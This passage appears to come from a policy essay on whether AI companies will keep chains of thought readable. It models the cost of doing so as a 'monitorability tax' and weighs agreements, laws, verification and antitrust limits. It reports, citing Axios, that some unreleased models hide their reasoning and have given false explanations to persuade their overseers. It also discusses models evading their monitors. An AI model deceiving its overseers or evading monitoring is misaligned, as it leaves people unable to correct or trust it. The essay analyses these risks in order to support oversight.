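Whether the companies can solve the problem themselves depends on the gain, which was 5 in the example. If the gain is below 3, neither company is tempted to abandon monitorability, because it would lose more than it gained. Between 3 and 6, both are tempted but would be better off if both preserved it, so they have a shared interest in an agreement. Above 6, they would rather both abandon it. With a gain of 8, for example, each would end up with 2 instead of 0.

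At that point the companies have no commercial reason to make an agreement, but other people may still need one. If each abandonment also does 10 units of harm to the rest of society, the total harm is 16. Preserving readable reasoning is then worthwhile overall until the gain from abandoning it exceeds 16, but a government would have to require it when the gain is between 6 and 16.

Delaney and colleagues' three remedies follow a similar logic. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a forum post by one of the report's co-authors, explains it. If preserving monitorability requires little sacrifice, companies could agree to do it. If it requires more, a government could require a monitorable chain of thought in every sufficiently advanced model, or refuse to buy models that fall below a set level of monitorability. An international agreement might be necessary if governments feared that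 such a rule would drive research abroad or leave their own companies behind. In the example, if B were in another country and abandoned monitorability, a fine that applied only to A would leave A with −3.

A voluntary agreement is most likely to last when the payoff for abandoning it is slightly above 3. At 3.5, a company that abandons it improves its position by 0.5, which mild embarrassment might outweigh. At 5, most of the incentive to abandon the agreement remains if the promise carries no penalty.

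### How large the tax might be

Nobody knows where in this range the industry falls, and the co-author writes that nobody can know the size of the tax until models without readable reasoning outperform the best models that have it. In an informal poll of technical AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches roughly human-level general ability, but the answers were opinions and varied hugely. The co-author guesses that companies would probably abandon readable reasoning if it made serving their customers more than about three times as expensive.

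Fortune cited measured savings in computing power that would make looped models two to ten times as efficient as standard ones. That range is too wide to settle the question, because the lower figure is below the co-author's threshold and the higher one is far above it. A saving in an experiment may also shrink in a frontier model, and a company that limits looping to keep reasoning legible, as OpenAI says it did, would get only part of it. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, claims that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has "fired the starting gun" on a race towards less readable models. The column makes the commercial attraction clear but does not estimate its size.

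Developers can test designs that outsiders never see, so they probably know the most about the monitorability tax. But a company that has found a large saving has good reason to keep it secret, which makes it harder for other companies to judge whether an agreement would last.

Some of the cost of keeping models monitorable has nothing to do with architecture. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI studied its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked their declining transparency partly to efforts to save computing power. Long chains of thought are slow and expensive when a company answers millions of requests. A company could make its models harder to monitor just by training them to write shorter ones, and an agreement on architecture wouldn't prevent that.

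### What a company loses by itself

The two-company example probably understates how much a company suffers from its own choice, because it assumes that both companies suffer equally when one abandons monitorability. A company that can't follow what its own agents are doing may lose work, suffer a security breach or have to stop using a model. TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*, which relays reporting by Axios, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are struggling to control unreleased models. Some of these models show less of their reasoning, and in some cases they have given false explanations to persuade human overseers. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of another Axios article, says that many employees of the two companies think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If a company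 can't release a model, it can't earn money from customers with it, even if the model is cheaper.

If abandoning readable reasoning by itself made a company lose more than 5, the company would preserve it without any agreement. Preserving it may also help a company recruit. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices. Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice.

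Self-interest is a real protection, but a company can easily underestimate its own expected losses. An average loss of 3 a year might come from a one in ten chance each year of an accident that causes a loss of 30. In nine years out of ten, managers would see only the gain of 5. OpenAI released Astra just after a serious accident, and it still accepted a substantial loss of monitorability to get what it considered a better-behaved model.

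### If monitorability falls anyway

If models become harder to monitor simply because they become more capable, as OpenAI mostly believes happened with Astra, an agreement on architecture could only slow the loss of monitorability. An agreement about results, such as the one proposed in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, would cover this case.

If a company's model could evade its monitor, the company would have to stop using the model internally until it improved the monitor, found better ways to read the model's internal states, or undid the change that made the reasoning less informative. Unlike a ban on one design, this rule would let companies replace readable reasoning with something better.

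Delaying opaque designs could also backfire. The 2025 report's co-author worries that if an agreement held for a few years and then collapsed, companies would rush to apply huge amounts of computing power to the forbidden designs, causing a sudden and dangerous jump in ability. He is undecided, but guesses that readable reasoning is still worth preserving for the extra years of insight. That seems right, since people could use those years to study models and find other ways to oversee them. An agreement could also reduce the danger by letting companies increase opaque serial depth in small steps, with tests after each one. Delaney and colleagues want outside researchers to develop ways to monitor and control the next generation of designs in case the existing ones can't be preserved.

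### Obstacles to an agreement

To verify an agreement on architecture, an inspector needs to know something about the model's design, not just read its chain of thought, and companies want to keep their designs secret.

Redwood Research's proposal for verified reports on depth, which relies partly on whistleblowers, might solve this within one country. Solving it between rival governments would be harder, because an employee who told a foreign inspector that their company was cheating could face punishment much worse than dismissal. Delaney and colleagues ask governments to develop verification methods now, before they know whether they will need a national rule or a treaty. This is sensible, because a government that waits until companies have adopted opaque designs may be too late.

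A ban on unlimited opaque serial depth is easier to write than a limit on moderate increases. One participant in the online discussion points out that designs with no limit on this depth can be defined exactly, so a ban on them is feasible. But the ban would still allow a model like Astra, whose depth OpenAI says is at most twice GPT-4's. To restrict such models, the parties would have to agree on a maximum depth.

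Competition law is a more immediate obstacle for companies. If competitors agree not to use a cheaper design, a customer could accuse them of conspiring to keep prices high or quality low. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Amodei has said that the US government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" before companies could safely discuss pacing their work.

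Under the White House accord of September 2026, the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety suggests this could be the most important part of the document if it works as the waiver Amodei wanted. But the accord has no legal force, so it is probably weak protection against a private lawsuit. Companies would take less risk by agreeing to publish the same measurements, since each would remain free to choose its own design. A law could go further and impose the restriction itself, so the companies wouldn't need an agreement that a court might forbid.

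An agreement among American companies would also leave out the Chinese developers of open-weight models, who are not known to have promised anything about readable reasoning. Axios reports that US companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where such models are closing the gap. If a developer outside the agreement adopted an opaque design, it would gain an advantage over the companies still bound by the agreement. Fines under the agreement would still discourage those companies from following, but they would have a strong reason to ask for the agreement to be scrapped.

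Chinese developers may still keep their models' reasoning readable. DeepSeek accepted a small loss of performance to make R1's reasoning easier to read. Compliance is also much easier to check when a model's weights are public, because outsiders can inspect its design. But they can do so only after its release, when copies may already be widespread and nobody can recall them.

### Moves towards a joint commitment in 2026

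As of early December 2026, no group of companies appears to have made a joint commitment on architecture. The closest is the Frontier Model Forum's nonbinding recommendation in January to prefer designs that need text. The opening proposal in the online discussion is to start with a joint statement by the companies, or a shared call for legislation, instead of a full ban.

Company leaders have instead called for broader limits. On 30 November, according to Ya Libnan, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before passing each threshold. The same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Either plan could require readable reasoning, but neither is reported to.

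*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains the most detailed plan. Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can see what it is doing. But none of his five principles for legislation, as summarised in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), mentions architecture or readable reasoning. The most relevant principle would let authorities stop the training or use of a model that lacks safety measures suited to its abilities. Legislators could make a minimum level of monitorability one of those measures. Another principle would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

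David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford its fixed costs and start-ups can't. He also said it wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use, but this objection mostly doesn't apply, since Amodei's principles cover companies working at or near the frontier. The objection about costs is stronger, especially for a rule on architecture, because a new company with little computing power may need an efficient design more than an established one does.

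Anthropic has also accepted some delays without waiting for an agreement. Mynavi News reports that the company postponed the start of its next model's initial training by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses certain new models in research to make the next generation more capable. The simple example doesn't predict these delays, so competition evidently doesn't determine everything a company does. But these measures don't commit Anthropic to readable reasoning, and Amodei doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough for the industry. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."
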